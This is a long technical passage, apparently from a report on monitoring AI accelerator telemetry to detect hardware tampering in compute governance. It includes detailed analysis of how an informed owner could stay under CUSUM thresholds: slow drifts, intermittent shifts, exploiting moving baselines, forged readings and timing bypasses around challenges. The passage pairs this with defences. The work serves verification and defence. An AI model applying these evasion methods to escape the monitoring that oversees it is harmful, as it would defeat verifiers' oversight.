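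On the harder of the two water data sets, MSET had 16% precision and 58% recall. About five in six of the readings it flagged were false alarms, yet it ranked second of seven methods on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Such scores can mislead when one event dominates the data, as in the other water set, where a single long anomaly made up 63% of the anomalous readings. Gerdes and Wang raised the LSTM's F1 score by 48% by tuning it to that event, but it then detected fewer separate events. A tamper monitor's performance should be measured by how many events it detects and how quickly, because one conspicuous modification could otherwise outweigh forty subtle ones.

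### Finding counterfeit and added parts

Gross's group also applied these methods to a problem close to tamper detection. Electronics emit radio waves as they work. *Using EMI signals to facilitate proactive fault monitoring in computer systems* (Gross, Dhanekula and colleagues, 2009) describes picking up these waves with antennas to look for faults. *Detecting counterfeit electronic components using EMI telemetric fingerprints* (Gross, Dhanekula and Lewis, 2012), a patent that goes back to a 2007 application, extends the idea to counterfeit parts.

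The detector runs a fixed program on a server known to be genuine and records the server's emissions. It splits the recording into frequency bands, tracks the strength of each band over time, and keeps the bands that correlate most strongly with the others as the server's fingerprint. The suspect server then runs the same program. A model trained on the genuine server predicts the suspect server's bands, and a sequential test examines the residuals.

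The antenna can be a wire with half an inch of insulation stripped off. It may miss a single counterfeit part if it is outside the case. Placing it inside gives a clearer signal but requires opening the machine. One illustration in the patent compares disk drives from two manufacturers at frequencies near 332 megahertz, but a different make of drive is a much larger change than a probe on one link.

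In a later patent, *Detecting unwanted components in a critical asset based on EMI fingerprints*, Gross, Dayringer and colleagues (2021) describe a system for detecting spy chips and "mod chips" attached to a board. They point out that an idle server emits mostly steady random noise, which can hide the small signature of an added chip. Their system therefore switches the server's load on and off rapidly, varying the proportion of time it is on so that the workload rises and falls in a smooth wave. MSET and an SPRT then compare the emissions with those of a clean server under the same load.

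The wave can also be used to check the antenna. The emissions should contain a peak at the frequency of the load, and if that peak is too weak, the system warns the user to inspect the antenna. A verifier could use the same check to detect that an owner has shielded a sensor. It would expose a replayed recording only if the verifier changed the load each time. The 2012 patent does suggest customised loads, because they make a fingerprint harder to fake. Lewis, Gross and colleagues describe another variant, in which a device inserted into the server collects the emissions.

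Patents don't have to show how reliably their methods work, so they are weak evidence of detection rates. The 2012 patent also assumes that all genuine servers of a type share one fingerprint. That seems optimistic for a test sensitive enough to find a small added device, given how much nominally identical GPUs differ in speed.

### What went wrong and what helped

Autocorrelation is the best-documented problem. In *Spectrum-Transformed Sequential Testing Method for Signal Validation Applications*, Gross and Hoyer (1992) ran an SPRT on two healthy neutron detectors at EBR-II, with two readings a second. They designed the test for a false alarm probability of 1% but measured a frequency of 7.3%.

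To fix this, they broke the signal down into sine waves, subtracted the eight strongest, and tested what remained. False alarms then fell to 0.9%, slightly below the design value. The filter achieved this without removing all the correlation. Only one of the 13 reactor signals they filtered passed a strict statistical test for randomness afterward.

This filter could remove evidence of slow tampering. Over a limited recording, a gradual drift looks much like part of a slow wave, so a filter fitted to that recording may subtract the drift along with the noise. It also subtracts the recording's average, including any shift present throughout. Gross and Hoyer report that filtering kept missed alarms within the design limit in simulations of subtle degradation, but they give no figures. A verifier could fit the waves to the reference period only, but random fluctuations in later data won't necessarily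 stay in step with them. The subtraction based on φ avoids that problem.

Gross and Schuster considered non-normal residuals much less harmful than correlated ones, but that did not hold everywhere. An MSET monitor for telemetry from the Space Shuttle's main engines raised many false alarms when it assumed normally distributed residuals, so its designers made the thresholds less sensitive.

Changes in workload cause false alarms when the baseline data do not include the new conditions. Paired sensors cancel such changes, MSET models them, and the patents avoid them by imposing a fixed load. The eBay comparison gives some support to modelling. MSET predicted the signals more accurately than the three alternatives that Gerdes and Wang tested alongside it, and raised fewer false alarms than the LSTM. In one signal they show, all of MSET's false alarms came near the end of the eight-week test.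 A baseline going out of date would produce that pattern, but one signal is not enough to establish that as the cause.

Recalibrating a sensor shifts its mean reading abruptly, even though the machine has not changed. Gross and Hoyer subtract each detector's average from its readings before comparing two detectors, which removes any constant difference in calibration. A monitor can repeat this step whenever a technician adjusts a sensor. According to Gross and Schuster, sensors in computers often fail sooner than the components they protect, sometimes while still giving plausible readings. MSET's estimate can temporarily substitute for a failed sensor's readings, as it did for an irreplaceable coolant flow meter at EBR-II.

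A monitor also needs a new baseline, in effect another Phase I, after a part is replaced. There is little published evidence on how well monitors recover after recalibrations and replacements. In a factory, the engineer can assume the new part is genuine. But if a verifier relearns the baseline after every repair an owner reports, any modification made during the repair becomes part of the baseline. The verifier would need to inspect the chip before accepting the new baseline.

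Computer makers also struggled with suspect parts that tested as healthy after technicians removed them, a problem the industry calls "no trouble found". Sun stored past telemetry so engineers could review what had happened. Urmanov and Bougaev list fewer "no trouble found" cases among the expected benefits, but give no before-and-after counts.

Operators tire of false alarms. At CAVIS, which monitors stored nuclear material, they became burdensome enough that the operators wanted a second system to monitor the first. To reduce false alarms, Oracle requires several anomalies before sending an alert. Its product documentation page, *Multivariate State Estimation Technique*, gives the example of two anomalies within five observations and instructs users to tune the false alarm settings on historical data before deployment.

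If each observation on a healthy machine has an independent 1% chance of looking anomalous, about one in a thousand five-observation windows will contain two or more anomalies. The two-in-five rule helps much less when false anomalies cluster, as they do with correlated residuals. It also ignores how strong each anomaly was. Raising the threshold of a CUSUM makes alarms rarer without discarding that information.

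### Carrying the rates over to chips

The measured false alarm rates are a poor guide to a governed fleet. Gross and Hoyer define their false alarm probability per reading, so their 0.9% means a false alarm about once a minute on healthy detectors. They chose this high rate so they could measure false alarms with tens of thousands of readings. Limiting 100,000 chips that report daily to one false alarm a month requires a rate about 27,000 times lower. At that level, rare extreme readings and correlations lasting weeks matter far more, and a reactor recording of little more than two hours is too short to capture either.

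The detection times also depend on cooperation. At Crystal River, the plant's staff supplied the sensor readings and recorded normal operation for training. When MSET found a discrepancy, they opened up the instruments and confirmed the fault. The owner of a governed chip might control the readings and the training data, and refuse to allow an inspection.

The methods used in industrial and server monitoring carry over to AI chip telemetry better than the numerical results do. A verifier can estimate each reading from related ones, filter out correlation and impose a known load whether or not the owner is honest, provided the readings are authentic. In the reactor and server work, the main threat to authenticity was a sensor that drifted or broke. A failing sensor doesn't adjust its readings to match the model's predictions, as a dishonest owner might.

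## Slow tampering by someone who knows the test

An owner who wants to tamper unnoticed will probably know a good deal about the monitor. An agreement might specify the test, including its allowance k and threshold h, and the owner can estimate the baseline from the same chip. The owner can then choose the size and timing of the shift so that the CUSUM accumulates as little evidence as possible.

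### How CUSUM responds to the three patterns

The simplest option for the tamperer is a lasting shift smaller than the one the test was designed to detect. In the fleet of 100,000 chips, a CUSUM designed for δ = 1 takes about 27 years to detect a shift of 0.25, which is below its allowance. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.25 takes 334 days.

The average delay in such a case can be finite, although Wu and Yang conclude that it is infinite. Their proof treats CUSUM as many tests with different starting points, each with an infinite average delay. But CUSUM raises an alarm when any one of these tests crosses the threshold, and the shortest of many such delays can have a finite average.

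The mistuned test has about an 11% chance of catching a given chip over the chip's three-year working life. An owner may accept that risk when tampering with one chip, but not when tampering with many. If 1,000 chips had this shift, the fleet would produce about four alarms a month instead of one.

A slow drift gives the owner more time before the alarm. If the mean rises by r per day, it reaches the allowance k after k/r days. The sum then grows at an increasing rate and reaches the threshold h after another √(2h/r) days. The table gives the total in days, ignoring noise, which usually makes the alarm somewhat earlier. Each CUSUM's threshold is set to allow one false alarm a month across the fleet.

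| Drift per day | k = 0.5 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101 | 95 | 107 |
| 0.001 | 662 | 471 | 424 |
| 0.0003 | 1,962 | 1,237 | 962 |

When the drift is 0.01 a day, the CUSUM's allowance, k, hardly matters because the drift soon adds up to a large shift. Only the CUSUM with the smallest k would typically raise an alarm before the chip is retired if the drift is 0.0003 a day.

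Suppose the owner tampers intermittently, causing a shift of 1 on one day in five, chosen at random. The average shift is then 0.2. The CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 takes about 25 years to detect this, even though each shift is the size it was designed for, because the sum falls more over four clean days than it rises on one tampered day. The CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.25 takes about 510 days. Long bursts are easier to detect. If the owner tampered for 30 days without a break, the CUSUM designed for 1 would usually raise an alarm during the first burst.

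Tampering could also change how two signals vary together without moving either mean, and a test designed only for shifts in the mean could miss such a change altogether. Wu and Yang simulated a rise in the correlation between two signals from 0 to 0.5, using a test designed for a rise to 0.3. The mismatch reduced the evidence per reading by about a fifth.

### Adding tests for slow changes

The easiest remedy is to run CUSUMs with several values of k in parallel. As calculated earlier, using three adds about 10% to the detection delay when the permitted false alarms are divided among them. Adding a fourth for a shift of 0.1 would help little at one reading a day, because its average delay is longer than the chip's working life.

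A plain sum of all residuals since monitoring began can detect weaker shifts if its threshold grows in proportion to its standard deviation. If the verifier tests the sum once a year for three years and allots half of the permitted false alarms to these tests, the threshold is 3.85 standard deviations of the sum.

If tampering starts on the first day, the first annual test has an 82% chance of detecting a shift of 0.25. The third has an 87% chance of detecting a shift of 0.15, which the CUSUM designed for 0.25 would take more than three years to detect on average. Allowing that CUSUM half as many false alarms raises its delay for a shift of 0.25 only from 334 to 356 days.

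The plain sum detects late tampering poorly. If an owner waits two years before causing a shift of 0.25, the third annual test has only a 14% chance of detecting it. The sum also accumulates baseline errors. If the verifier estimated each chip's baseline from 100 readings, about 13,000 untampered chips would fail the third test. The sum is therefore suitable only for signals with a very accurate baseline.

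A scan statistic avoids the problem of late tampering by adding up only a recent window, such as the last 365 days. Because the verifier tests a new window every day, the threshold has to rise to about 4.3 standard deviations to keep false alarms to one a month. The scan then detects a lasting shift of 0.25 about as quickly as the CUSUM designed for it. It helps most against tampering of a known duration, as with the 12-month scan for nuclear losses. Searching over all durations turns it into the GLR test.

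### How much can stay hidden

There is a limit to what an owner can hide from a CUSUM. The value of S is the largest total excess over k since any starting point. If no alarm has occurred, then for every run of n consecutive readings,

(sum of the n residuals) − nk < h,

and therefore

average residual < k + h/n.

This is certain whatever the owner does, because it follows from the definition of the test. The table gives the limit for the fleet's three CUSUMs. Their thresholds are 14.2, 26.7 and 49.0 because the three CUSUMs share the permitted false alarms.

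| Days without an alarm | k = 0.5 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.92 | 2.92 | 5.03 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 1.14 | 1.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 365 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 1,095 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The lowest figure in each row applies, so a year without alarms means the average residual was below 0.26. As n grows, h/n shrinks towards zero, leaving only k. A lasting shift above k will eventually cause an alarm, but a smaller one may continue undetected.

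How close an owner can get to k depends on what the owner controls. If the sensor readings are not falsified, random noise adds to the shift and can push the sum over the threshold. An owner who faces one CUSUM at a time and accepts a 5% chance of detection over three years can sustain a shift of only about 0.21 under the test designed for δ = 1, even though k is 0.5. Under the test designed for δ = 0.25, the owner can sustain about 0.08. With the 8-watt scatter from the earlier power example, these shifts are 1.7 watts and 0.6 watts.

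An owner who can see the readings can do better by calculating S and tampering only while it is low. Suppose the test is designed for δ = 1, and the owner causes a shift of 1 whenever S is below 5 and stops whenever it is higher. S then stays around 5, and the average shift is close to 0.5, again with roughly a 5% chance of an alarm in three years. The verifier could prevent this by encrypting the readings, but an owner who must check outgoing data for leaked secrets will probably insist on seeing them.

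The limits are in standard deviations, so an owner can hide less when the residuals have less scatter. For example, halving the scatter of the power readings halves the number of watts an owner can hide.

### Stealthy attacks on industrial plants

Security researchers have studied the same problem in factories and utilities, where an attacker falsifies sensor readings to push a plant into a dangerous state. *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) assumes that the attacker knows the plant model, the CUSUM's parameters and the control commands. It derives the limit above for a constant bias, where an attacker who wants to stay hidden for n readings can shift each one by at most h/n + k.

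They tested three strategies on a simulated chemical reactor that became unsafe when its pressure exceeded 3,000 kilopascals:

- A surge attack falsifies the readings as much as possible at once, then holds the CUSUM at its threshold.
- A bias attack adds the same small error to every reading.
- A geometric attack starts with tiny errors and increases them towards the end.

Each attack lasted 20 simulated hours. The surge attack did little damage because the CUSUM reached its threshold when the reactor had barely begun to respond. After that, the attacker could add only very small errors. Geometric attacks were the most successful. The CUSUM failed to detect the stealthy attacks, but the reactor remained safe with the chosen thresholds. Without such a limit on the errors, falsifying the pressure sensor alone could make the reactor unsafe in about 20 hours.

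Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, argue that detection rates are meaningless against an attacker who always stays below the threshold, because the rate is always zero. They propose judging a monitor by how much damage an attacker can do undetected, plotted against the average time between false alarms. For chips, the verifier could plot hidden watts or hidden computing power instead of damage.

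The measurements come from a room-sized water treatment plant. In one experiment, the attacker reported a tank's water level as rising more slowly than it was, and water spilled if the error exceeded 0.3 metres. When the detector tested each reading separately, undetected attacks could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. A CUSUM with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms prevented the spill.

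This supports using CUSUM, but the false alarm rate is far too high for a governed fleet. At that rate, 100,000 monitors would raise about 850,000 false alarms a day. The estimate is also based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of clean operation. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let the attacker tamper more without being detected.

Better models of the plant also reduced the damage. In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage the filters. This took less than three minutes against the simplest of three models and more than five against the best, but the attack eventually succeeded against all three. In simulations of a power grid, models that included the control commands cut the possible deviation roughly tenfold compared with models based on past readings alone.

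Attacks on physical equipment were harder to hide than attacks on sensors. An attacker who falsifies a reading knows exactly what the monitor will receive, but one who manipulates a pump or generator cannot fully predict the effect. Similarly, a chip owner who forges telemetry can stay at k indefinitely, while one who modifies a chip whose sensors still report accurately has to leave a margin for noise.

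Both studies ran CUSUM on the absolute value of each deviation. For normally distributed residuals, this averages 0.8 standard deviations, so the allowance must be higher than that to prevent constant false alarms. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) used squared residuals, which average 1 for a single sensor and need an allowance above 1. Both methods can catch attackers who might push in any direction, but they leave more room for a lasting bias. For a single chip signal, a pair of CUSUMs, one for upward shifts and one for downward shifts, can use an allowance as small as 0.125.

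Murguia and Ruths consider attacks that never raise an alarm. But an attacker may be able to raise a few alarms without being detected, because some would occur even without an attack. In *Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems*, Gualandi and Papadopoulos extend the CUSUM analysis to stealthy attacks that involve several alarms. In the fleet example, a verifier who dismissed isolated alarms as chance would let an owner tamper in ways that occasionally raise one.

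### Baselines that absorb the tampering

So far the baseline has been fixed, but many monitoring systems update it continuously because ageing and seasonal changes would otherwise cause false alarms. A simple version moves the baseline a fraction λ of the way towards each new reading. With λ = 0.01, the baseline follows changes that last much longer than 100 readings.

If the readings drift by r per day, such a baseline eventually lags behind them by r/λ. The residual then stays at that value while the true shift keeps growing. With λ = 0.01, a drift of 0.001 standard deviations a day produces a steady residual of 0.1, which is below the allowance of the most sensitive of the three CUSUMs. After three years, the readings will have moved by 1.1 standard deviations. With a fixed baseline, the most sensitive CUSUM would have raised an alarm after about 14 months.

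A drift slower than λk per day can continue without the average residual ever exceeding k. For k = 0.125 and λ = 0.01, a drift at this limit adds up to 1.4 standard deviations over three years, or 11 watts in the power example.

Sudden steps can also go undetected. After a step of 0.25, the residual falls below the allowance of 0.125 within about 70 days as the baseline catches up. By then the total excess over the allowance is only about 4, well below the threshold of 44.6. A step of 1 is easier to detect because its excess over an allowance of 0.5 adds up to about 15, slightly more than the threshold of 13.1.

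The verifier can keep a frozen copy of the original baseline alongside the moving one. The distance between the two shows how far the chip's readings have moved in total. But that distance also includes any change caused by ageing. If ageing raised every chip's readings by 0.3 standard deviations a year, the CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.25 would raise alarms across the whole fleet after about 16 months.

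A physical ageing model could predict this movement from the chip's age, temperature and workload, so that the verifier tests only the remainder. The drift an owner can hide then depends on how accurately the model predicts ageing for an individual chip. If the model can be wrong by 0.1 standard deviations a year, an owner could hide a drift of that size, or 0.3 over three years. No published ageing model for AI accelerator telemetry appears to have shown such accuracy.

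The verifier can check both the chip and the ageing model by taking new measurements at inspections. Suppose the verifier took 200 independent readings before delivery and takes 200 more during an inspection, with the same trusted equipment and standard task. If the average has shifted by half a standard deviation, that shift equals five standard errors of the difference between the two averages, however slowly it developed. The verifier still has to rule out ageing, for example by comparing the chip with a similar one that never left the verifier's custody.

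An owner might remove a device before an announced inspection. A shift that took years to build up would then disappear in one day, and the CUSUM for downward shifts could detect the drop. A shift of 1 that disappears at once and stays away takes about 26 days to detect, so to avoid detection the owner would have to remove the device slowly or put it back soon afterward. Unannounced inspections would leave less time for either.

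### Where there is nothing to accumulate

All these tests assume that tampering changes the residuals. If someone modifies the chip before the verifier measures the baseline, the baseline includes the modification and δ is zero. Comparing the chip with others of the same model might reveal a large change, but not one smaller than the normal variation between chips. The verifier therefore has to control the chip's history up to the reference period or inspect the chip physically.

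Some tampering, such as attaching a device that has its own power supply and adds no measurable delay, may leave no trace in the measured signals. The log-likelihood ratio is then zero for every reading, so the running sum never reaches the threshold. More readings from the same sensors would not help, though a sensor for another physical effect might.

Forged telemetry is the most serious case, because the owner can replace incriminating readings with ones that match the baseline. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in Iran in 2010, is a real example of this kind of forgery. According to Cárdenas and colleagues, it could alter the data that industrial controllers returned without the plant's operators noticing. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls all the sensors and equipment can keep the residuals at zero while driving the plant into any state.

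A simple check can still catch careless forgeries. An owner who reports a constant residual just below k does not trigger the CUSUM, but genuine residuals should be negative about half the time. An alarm after 21 positive residuals in a row would catch this forgery, and would occur by chance only about once every six weeks across the fleet. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) develops a more general test for such non-random patterns and simulates it alongside CUSUM. The owner could defeat the 21-residual check by adding realistic noise to the forged readings.

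The noise in a sensor's readings can identify the sensor. An abstract listed by CPS-VO, an online archive of cyber-physical systems research, reports that noise fingerprints detected some attacks on a water treatment plant that were designed to raise no alarms. The fingerprints identified many sensors with more than 90% accuracy. Even at 99% accuracy, a verifier checking one sensor on each of 100,000 chips would misidentify about 1,000 sensors in each round of checks.

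### Unpredictable challenges and independent sensors

A verifier can make forgery harder by asking for an answer the owner could not have prepared. The memory test by Monfared and colleagues sends new random numbers with each challenge, so the owner cannot reuse an old answer. The wait before each challenge is also random, with every length up to a maximum equally likely.

An owner who can switch a bypass on and off can exploit these waiting times. Suppose the owner uses it only during the first tenth of the maximum wait after each challenge. The bypass is then active about 19% of the time, but only 10% of the challenges arrive while it is on. Exponentially distributed waits remove this advantage because knowing the time since the last challenge doesn't help the owner predict when the next one will come. Monfared and colleagues see no practical benefit in such waits for their own test.

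With exponentially distributed waits between challenges, the share of challenges that arrive while a bypass is active equals, on average, the share of time it is active, whatever schedule the owner chooses. A bypass that is active one day in five and shifts the response time by 1 therefore shifts the average response time by 0.2. This holds only if the owner cannot switch the bypass off between receiving a challenge and answering it.

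Challenges can also test the sensor itself. In *Distort to Detect, not Affect*, Sourav and Chen (2022) continuously add tiny distortions to a sensor's readings, for example within 0.5% of its operating range, to detect an attacker who disables the sensor and sends fake readings in its place. Using recorded data from two smart grid systems, they detected such attacks accurately in fewer than 100 samples.

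A protected sensor on a chip could add half a standard deviation to each reading or subtract it, in a secret order known to the verifier. When the verifier multiplies each residual by its secret sign, the average is 0.5 if the sensor is genuine and 0 if the readings are forged without the pattern. In the fleet example, a CUSUM would detect the drop from 0.5 to 0 in about 95 days at one reading a day. The method would not expose an owner who intercepts the genuine readings and subtracts a constant from each, because the secret pattern would remain intact. Signing the readings protects against that, as long as the owner cannot obtain the signing key.

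With independent sensors, an owner has to forge several readings that are consistent with each other. In the water plant data from Urbina and colleagues, models that used correlated signals limited the damage more than models of single signals, assuming the attacker controlled only one of the correlated signals. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues used the connection between two stages of a water treatment process to detect attacks downstream of where they occurred.

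In the earlier example of two power meters with a correlation of 0.9, predicting one meter's reading from the other reduces the scatter to 44% of its original size. An owner who can forge only one reading can therefore hide only 44% as many watts for the same k.

But both meters sit on the chip's own board, where the owner could reach both. The verifier could more easily protect a meter on the power feed of a whole rack, though it would be less sensitive. If each of 50 chips contributes 8 watts of independent scatter, the rack's total scatters by 57 watts, and a hidden 2-watt device on one chip can't be distinguished from the noise. Such devices on all 50 chips would draw 100 watts in total, which the verifier could detect within about two weeks of daily readings from the rack's meter.

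## Testing the monitor and acting on its alarms

The delays and false alarm rates in the fleet examples come from formulas that assume independent, normally distributed residuals and an accurate baseline, so the verifier should measure a monitor's performance on real telemetry before relying on it. A reasonable acceptance test would replay untampered data to count false alarms, add artificial tampering to the same data to measure detection, and let a red team (people hired to attack the system) tamper with real hardware.

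### Replaying untampered data

In a replay, the monitor runs on recorded telemetry from chips that the verifier believes are clean, and every alarm counts as false. No single chip has a record long enough to demonstrate an average run length of 3 million days, so the verifier has to pool many chips. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* justifies pooling by showing that, as the threshold rises, CUSUM's time to a false alarm approaches an exponential distribution, under which false alarms arrive at a constant rate. In *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022), 10 million simulated runs came close to this distribution even at an average run length of 200.

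The number of false alarms in the pooled data therefore roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the true average run length were 3 million chip-days, a replay of 9 million chip-days would have a 5% chance of containing no alarms. A replay of that length with no alarms therefore supports the claimed run length with 95% confidence. Three alarms in the same data would give a best estimate of 3 million, with a 95% interval from about 1 million to 15 million.

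Engineers use the same arithmetic to test equipment reliability. The US defence test centre STAT T&E COE (2013) describes a "three times rule", under which a system runs for three times the required mean time between failures and may fail at most once. Passing gives 80% confidence that the system meets the requirement. The chip monitor would pass if it raised at most one alarm in 9 million chip-days.

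A short test will often reject a good monitor. The table shows how much data the verifier needs to support a run length of 3 million with 95% confidence, and how often a monitor with a true run length of 10 million would pass.

| Alarms allowed | Chip-days needed | Replay with 100,000 chips (k = 0.5) | Chance that the better monitor passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 million | about 116 days | 41% |
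| 1 | 14.2 million | about 168 days | 58% |
| 3 | 23.3 million | about 259 days | 79% |
| 5 | 31.5 million | about 341 days | 90% |

The replay times include an extra 26 days because each CUSUM starts at zero and needs about that long to climb to its threshold, even for a false alarm. For the CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.25, the climb takes about 11 months, and ignoring it can make the test worthless. If every chip's baseline were too low by 0.1 standard deviations, a 90-day replay of 100,000 chips would most likely show no alarms, although the fleet would later produce hundreds a month.

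Pooling also assumes that the chips are independent. A hundred thousand chips observed for four months experience only one or two seasons and perhaps a few driver updates, so the replay provides little evidence about problems that affect the whole fleet at once. The data must also come from a trustworthy source, such as the manufacturer's own data centre, where the workloads may differ from the owner's.

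### When there is too little data

With less data, the verifier can use the bootstrap, which creates artificial records by drawing repeatedly from real ones. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) uses it to set CUSUM limits when the distribution of clean readings is unknown. In the basic procedure, the verifier chooses a threshold, runs the CUSUM on many resampled series, and raises the threshold if the average run length is too short or lowers it if too long. For correlated readings, *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) resamples blocks of consecutive values instead of individual ones. Ten-day blocks preserve a daily temperature cycle but not a seasonal one, so resampling can't replace a long replay.

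The bootstrap can also account for errors in the baseline. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, designed a CUSUM for an average run length of 100 and found that the true figure still varied substantially between baselines estimated from 1,000 past readings. They re-estimate the baseline from many resampled data sets, see how much the required threshold varies, and choose one high enough to guarantee the intended run length with, say, 90% probability. Setting the threshold so that the run length is right on average doesn't protect against short run lengths, because a few very long ones pull the average up. It can even make short ones more common.

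In the fleet example with δ = 1 and 100 baseline readings per chip, a 90% guarantee for each chip raises the threshold from 13.1 to about 17.2 and the delay from 26 to 35 days. The fleet would then have about 1.5 times the intended number of false alarms, compared with 13 times without the adjustment. Most of the excess would come from the tenth of chips that the guarantee doesn't cover.

Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, argue that differences between baselines are irrelevant for a "self-starting" CUSUM, which updates its estimates with every reading and collects a fresh set of initial readings after each alarm. Averaged over many restarts, its run length exactly matches the intended value. This suits a factory better than a governed chip, because a clean chip will probably never raise a false alarm and so will keep its first baseline for life. Continuous updating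 would also absorb a slow drift into the baseline. Gandy and Kvaløy's guarantee therefore fits the verifier's problem better.

### Adding artificial tampering

The verifier adds known shifts to the clean recordings to measure how well the monitor detects them. Burr and colleagues propose this approach for nuclear plants. They take the normal behaviour of the residuals from real plant data, add simulated effects of misuse, and judge a system by the probability of an alarm in each diversion scenario.

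For chips, the scenarios should include lasting steps, slow drifts and intermittent changes of several sizes, starting on random dates. The verifier should add these changes to the raw measurements, so that the test accounts for any signal that the baseline and the autocorrelation filter might remove. For each scenario, the report should give the probability of an alarm within a fixed period and the distribution of delays, with confidence intervals. In theory, the CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.25 will detect a step of that size within a year about two times in three. A test on 1,000 independent chips would estimate that probability to within about 3 percentage points.

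Using each chip's record ten times with different starting dates produces ten runs but much less than ten times the information. The confidence intervals should therefore reflect the number of chips, or they will be too narrow. Runs that end without an alarm must stay in the results as "not detected", because leaving them out would make the average delay look too short, especially for the weakest shifts.

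Burr and colleagues acknowledge that their detection probabilities depend on how well the simulation represents misuse, and they leave that uncertainty to future work. The uncertainty is a larger problem for chips because Harrison and colleagues found few measurements of how realistic board attacks change a signal. Testers can inject a shift of 0.25 to measure how quickly the monitor detects it, but they can't learn from this whether a real tap would cause a shift of that size.

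### Letting a red team tamper

The red team should therefore first build the devices and measure δ, then make δ as small as possible. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) points out that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica of the monitored system and use only attacks that have proved reliable. The red team should have the same advantages, including its own chips and full knowledge of the test.

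Cankaya's working paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way for rival states to check each other's use of AI hardware, mainly by tapping network traffic and recomputing samples of the work. For every stage from the first prototype onward, Cankaya treats it as an open question whether a red team could run undeclared workloads on monitored hardware at a significant scale and get the results out.

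The experiment also needs controls, because installing a device means opening the enclosure, unplugging cables and reseating parts, and any of these steps might shift the residuals. The red team should do the same work on some chips without installing anything, and the people judging the alarms shouldn't know which chips have a device. Otherwise, alarms caused by maintenance work could be mistaken for detected taps.

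If the monitor catches 20 attacks out of 20, the true chance of a miss could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering that figure to 1% takes about 300 attacks with no misses. The calculation applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and an owner might use a different kind.

### What an alarm means

Suppose the acceptance test confirms an average run length of 3 million, and owners tamper with 1 chip in 10 million per day (this rate is purely an assumption). A fleet of 100,000 chips would then have an average of 0.3 cases of tampering and one chance alarm a month. If the monitor eventually detects every case, about 23% of alarms are true. If it detects only half of them, the share falls to 13%.

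A recheck with new readings can remove most of the chance alarms. With error rates of 1%, an SPRT lets through one chance alarm in 100 and keeps 99% of the true ones, which raises the share of true alarms to about 97%. The result still depends on the assumed rate of tampering:

| Tampering rate per chip-day | True alarms before the recheck | True alarms after the recheck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 75% | 99.7% |
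| 1 in 10 million | 23% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 million | 3% | 75% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.3% | 23% |

The recheck must not use the readings that caused the alarm. A clean chip sets off an alarm only when an unusual run of its readings looks much like those from a tampered chip, so reusing that run would make the recheck confirm almost every false alarm.

These figures leave out innocent changes, which persist and so survive the recheck. The Lablup data implied, very roughly, 530 slowdowns a year per 10,000 chips. If 1% of these slowdowns looked like tampering, a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce 4.4 innocent alarms a month. Only about 5% of all alarms would be true, and the recheck would raise this to only 6%.

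| Alarms per month, 100,000 chips | Before the recheck | After the recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1 | 0.01 |
| Innocent change | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Tampering | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Share that are true | 5% | 6% |

Making the recheck stricter would hardly change the last row. To separate tampering from ordinary faults, the verifier needs a different kind of evidence.

### From remeasurement to inspection

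It makes sense to start with cheap steps that cause the owner little disruption, and to inspect the hardware only if those steps don't explain the alarm.

| Step | What it can tell apart | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remeasure | a chance alarm from a lasting change | the cause of the change, or tampering that has stopped |
| Swap the workload or slot | a change in the chip's board from one in its job or surroundings | whether a change on the board is a fault or a device |
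| Compare with maintenance records | a change with a recorded explanation from one without | tampering during a recorded repair |
| Inspect physically | an added or altered part from wear | a device already removed, or a change inside the silicon |
| Reset the statistic | nothing by itself | whether the baseline is still valid |

Remeasuring takes about 9 readings on average for a shift of 1, but about 144 for a shift of 0.25. At one reading a day, 144 readings take almost five months, so the verifier would want the right to take readings more often after an alarm. An owner who can see the telemetry may notice the alarm and switch the bypass off, and the SPRT will then clear the chip. The old readings can't show whether the chip was tampered with, because a chance alarm and tampering that has stopped leave similar records.

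More detailed records might help resolve alarms, and Burr and colleagues list this among the reasons for collecting frequent process data in nuclear plants. A limit on outgoing data needn't prevent the use of such records. In Cankaya's proposal, only hashes of the evidence leave the facility at first, while the owner keeps the data. The verifier can later demand the data behind any hash, and the owner can't alter the data without changing the hash. If protected sensors hashed their detailed readings, the verifier could request those from the weeks before an alarm and look for a bypass that switched on with certain jobs.

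Running the standard task shows whether an unusual workload caused the alarm. Moving the board to another slot shows whether the shift follows the board or stays with the old slot's power, cooling and cables. A shift that stays with the old slot doesn't clear the owner, because someone could have tapped the cable. Reseating a board can also fix a bad connection or give the owner a chance to remove a device, so an inspector should seal the board first and watch the move.

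If the maintenance records list a firmware update around the time the CUSUM was last at zero, and other updated chips shifted by the same amount, the update is a plausible explanation. But the owner writes the records and could add a false repair entry after the alarm. Sending the verifier a hash of the log each day would prevent the owner from backdating entries, though not from making false entries in advance.

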